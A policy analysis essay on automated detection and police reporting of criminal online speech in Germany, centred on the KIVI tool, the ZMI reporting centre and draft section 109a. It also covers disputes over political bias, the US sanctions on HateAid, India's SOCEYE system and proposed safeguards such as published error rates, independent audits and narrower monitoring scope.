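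The state leaders agreed on the draft on 25 June 2026 and plan to sign it by January 2027, according to Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). The state parliaments then have to approve it before the planned start on 1 August 2027. Its main rules are:

- A person must check each hit without delay. If the person doesn't confirm it, the authority deletes the personal data at once. It must delete them after 30 days even if nobody has checked the hit.
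- The authorities may not search for specific personal data, such as a particular person's name.
- They may forward personal data to other authorities if they suspect certain crimes and the data are needed to investigate or prosecute them.
- They must validate the software before use and regularly afterwards, and carry out a data protection impact assessment.
- They must publish a yearly report on the main results, and tell a provider about the software if they take supervisory action against that provider.

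The forwarding rule covers only crimes connected with particular bans in Germany's youth media protection treaty, which include incitement, Nazi symbols and depictions of violence, but not ordinary insult. It also forbids using the data for other purposes, so sending findings to an intelligence service for general monitoring appears unlawful under the draft.

Section 109a of the draft would explicitly cover content behind access restrictions, whereas KIVI doesn't currently search closed groups, according to the Thüringer Staatskanzlei. The version in *Ninth State Treaty amending state treaties on media law* (2025), which the states sent to the European Commission, already included this provision. The draft doesn't distinguish between a website that requires an age check and a group whose members expect privacy, although scanning the group is a much greater intrusion.

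Industry groups objected to the first draft. VAUNET, the association of private broadcasters, supported a legal basis but wanted the law to exclude broadcasting and professional journalism, which it considers an unlikely source of hate speech. In its *Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder zur Anpassung des Medienstaatsvertrags* (2025), VAUNET also asked the states to ban AI tools run by other companies, reserve the legal assessment for people, and require disclosure in each case. The agreed draft includes the disclosure requirement and a human check of every hit, but it still covers broadcasting and doesn't rule out services like Amazon's.

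The internet industry association eco was more critical. Platforms would have to give the authorities a technical interface for KIVI where this is reasonable, and eco's *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder* (2025) asks the states to drop this duty, which remains in the draft. It points out that European data protection authorities have fined companies for failing to protect users from automated data collection, the method KIVI uses. It also warns that the duty could conflict with the DSA, which already harmonises how online services deal with illegal content. The country-of-origin principle that defeated Germany's reporting duty could also cause problems for the interface duty, although the draft states that the EU directive containing this principle still applies.

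Commissions currently decide on youth protection in the media, but a separate reform could remove this internal check. A November 2026 draft would make the commissions advisory and leave the decisions to the heads of the media authorities, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026).

### The dispute over political bias

The ZMI gives each politically motivated case a first label. From June 2021 to July 2025, it assigned cases as follows.

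| Category | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 22,957 | 49.0% |
| Other | 19,037 | 40.6% |
| Foreign ideology | 4,120 | 8.8% |
| Religious ideology | 514 | 1.1% |
| Left-wing | 233 | 0.5% |

The AfD asked for these figures because it suspected that the organisations supplying the ZMI might look mainly for right-wing posts and overlook other kinds of extremism. On this view, the ratio of almost 99 right-wing cases to every left-wing one is a sign of bias. The party also considers it highly problematic that non-governmental organisations help with what it sees as a state task. The AfD has an interest in the answer because some of its politicians have been investigated over posts, but that doesn't make the question unreasonable.

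The government replied that the labels are only first assessments and that the state police make the final classification after investigating. The ZMI checks its partners' work by giving them monthly feedback and discussing disputed cases with them and a judicial partner. These checks can reveal that a partner reports too many lawful posts, but not that it ignores criminal posts from one political camp, because the ZMI never sees what its partners don't report.

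The figures can't settle the dispute either, because the ratio of right-wing to left-wing cases is the true ratio of criminal posts multiplied by how many times as likely a right-wing one is to reach the ZMI. If both kinds are equally likely to reach it, there are about 99 right-wing criminal posts for each left-wing one. If a right-wing post is ten times as likely to reach it, the true ratio is about 10 to 1. There would be equal numbers of right-wing and left-wing criminal posts only if right-wing ones were about 99 times as likely to reach it.

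Part of the imbalance comes from the law. Section 86a was the most common offence in the ZMI's cases overall, and many of the symbols it bans are Nazi symbols. Denying Nazi genocide is also a crime, but many hostile statements from the far left fall under no specific offence. The choice of platform may also matter, since 61% of the reports from January 2024 to June 2025 concerned posts on X.

Another possible bias is towards protecting people in power. Section 188 makes insulting or defaming politicians a more serious offence if it could seriously hamper their public work. Among the cases that the ZMI could assign to a German authority, the share under Section 188 rose quickly.

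| Offence | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting or defaming politicians (section 188) | 16% | 38% | 45% |
| Banned symbols (section 86a) | 46% | 38% | 28% |
| Incitement to hatred (section 130) | 27% | 12% | 10% |

In the second quarter of 2025, section 188 accounted for 1,528 of 3,420 cases. Unlike ordinary insults, insults under this section can be prosecuted without a complaint from the victim if prosecutors see a special public interest and the politician doesn't object. Germany held a federal election in February 2025, which may explain some of the rise. The figures don't include the insulted politicians' parties, so they can't establish whether the system favours the government.

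### Victims' groups, civil liberties groups and the US government

Groups that support victims generally want more enforcement. HateAid, a German non-profit organisation, advises people who face abuse online, helps pay for their lawsuits and is a trusted flagger. It argues that people withdraw from public debate if nobody acts against those who threaten them. The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia makes a similar argument for KIVI. The authority's director, Tobias Schmid, says that protecting free expression requires a firm stand against hate. In August 2025 the German government was considering a new partner for the ZMI, a national association that documents antisemitic incidents.

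Civil liberties groups worry more about the reporting system itself. According to *Zentrale Meldestelle für strafbare Inhalte im Internet*, an overview by the news site Netzpolitik, some called the BKA's procedure for reports from hosting companies a break with the existing legal system that would have "unforeseeable consequences" for civil liberties. The overview also says Chancellor Friedrich Merz has had suspected insults prosecuted in hundreds of cases. Both sides say they are defending free expression, whether for people whom abuse drives offline or for people who fear a police visit. Nobody has measured the two effects in a way that allows comparison.

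The US government considers European enforcement a form of censorship. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including HateAid's two leaders, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon. It accused the five of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. Von Hodenberg and Ballon called the sanctions an act of repression, and the German government protested.

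The American position partly reflects a difference in law, since much of what section 130 punishes is protected speech in the United States. But the sanctions are a poor form of oversight. The State Department didn't have to prove that any particular notice from HateAid was wrong, and an entry ban does nothing for a user whose lawful post was removed. It also has no direct effect on KIVI or the ZMI. It may still discourage other organisations, including careful ones, from becoming trusted flaggers.

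### Where courts and regulators are weaker

All of these checks work only if the police obey courts and regulators can refuse the police. Neither is certain in Hyderabad, where the police run SOCEYE themselves. The OECD database lists human rights among the interests at stake, but it gives no error rate and names no body that checks the system. India's 2023 data protection law exempts crime detection from many of its duties and lets the central government exempt entire agencies.

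Police in India don't always follow court rulings on online speech. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which had made "grossly offensive" online messages a crime. Police kept opening cases under it for years, and in 2022 the court ordered them to stop. Software trained on old police cases could keep flagging such messages, because its training data would still label them as crimes.

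Human review is also a weaker safeguard in such a setting. An officer whose superiors want to find critics of the government may confirm a flag because it serves that aim. The software could then be highly accurate by its operator's standard and still be used for repression, so an audit of error rates alone would miss the main danger. The Rabat experts' warning about vague incitement laws matters more when the police can search everything people post.

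### Which safeguards would help?

Publishing error rates would be the easiest improvement. KIVI's staff already confirm or reject each hit, so the authorities could publish the tool's precision just by counting those decisions. Measuring recall would require reading a sample of unflagged posts. Section 109a requires validation and a yearly report on "main results", but doesn't require the report to include error rates. The authorities could add that requirement to the joint rules they have to write under the draft, without waiting for a new treaty.

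Feedback on outcomes would show whether the first legal opinions hold up. The ZMI receives none, and Berlin's prosecutors don't record why they close cases, so both would have to change their procedures. A short list of reasons, such as "lawful" or "author unknown", would be enough. The results would arrive late, because cases can take years. If managers turned the conviction rate into a target, staff might concentrate on easy cases, such as swastikas, and neglect threats that are harder to prove.

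Independent audits could show whether these systems are politically biased, which official statistics can't. For example, lawyers could collect 200 criminal posts each from far-left and far-right channels, and an auditor could test how many from each group KIVI flags. A gap of about ten percentage points between the groups would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The auditor would need the keyword lists and the list of monitored sites. To protect privacy, the authorities delete rejected hits under section 109a, so an auditor who arrived a year later would find only the confirmed ones. Keeping copies without the author's name wouldn't fully protect privacy, because anyone can search for the text of a public post and may find who wrote it. The authorities could instead let the auditor watch the reviews for a few weeks.

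Notifying the person reported is harder. Immediate notice would give a real suspect time to delete evidence, so the authorities would have to wait until the case was over. At present, German prosecutors who close a case have to inform the suspect only in some situations, for example if the police questioned that person as a suspect or the person asked to be told. Someone whose name the police obtained from a platform may therefore never learn of the investigation. A duty to inform everyone the police identified would close this gap. It should not cover authors who are still anonymous, because the authorities would have to identify them just to tell them that they did nothing wrong.

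Appeals work better against removals than against reports. Under the DSA, a platform that removes a post must normally give the user reasons and say whether it used automated means, and the user can complain. Reports to the police have no such procedure. An appeal couldn't take back a report that officers had already read, so it would be useful mainly for making the reporting centre, the ZMI and the police delete the person's data. Suspects can challenge a search warrant after the search, which may establish that the search was unlawful but can't undo it.

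Limiting the scope of monitoring prevents wrong reports without requiring better software. If the ZMI had left out section 188 in the second quarter of 2025, it would have had 1,892 cases to assign instead of 3,420. Politicians could still have filed complaints themselves, and threats against them would have remained reportable under other sections. However, local councillors may not have the time or staff to look for abuse. An authority could also restrict automated searches to threats and incitement and leave insults for their targets to report. The draft already limits scope by banning searches for particular people, and a similar rule for closed groups would protect more people than any improvement in accuracy.
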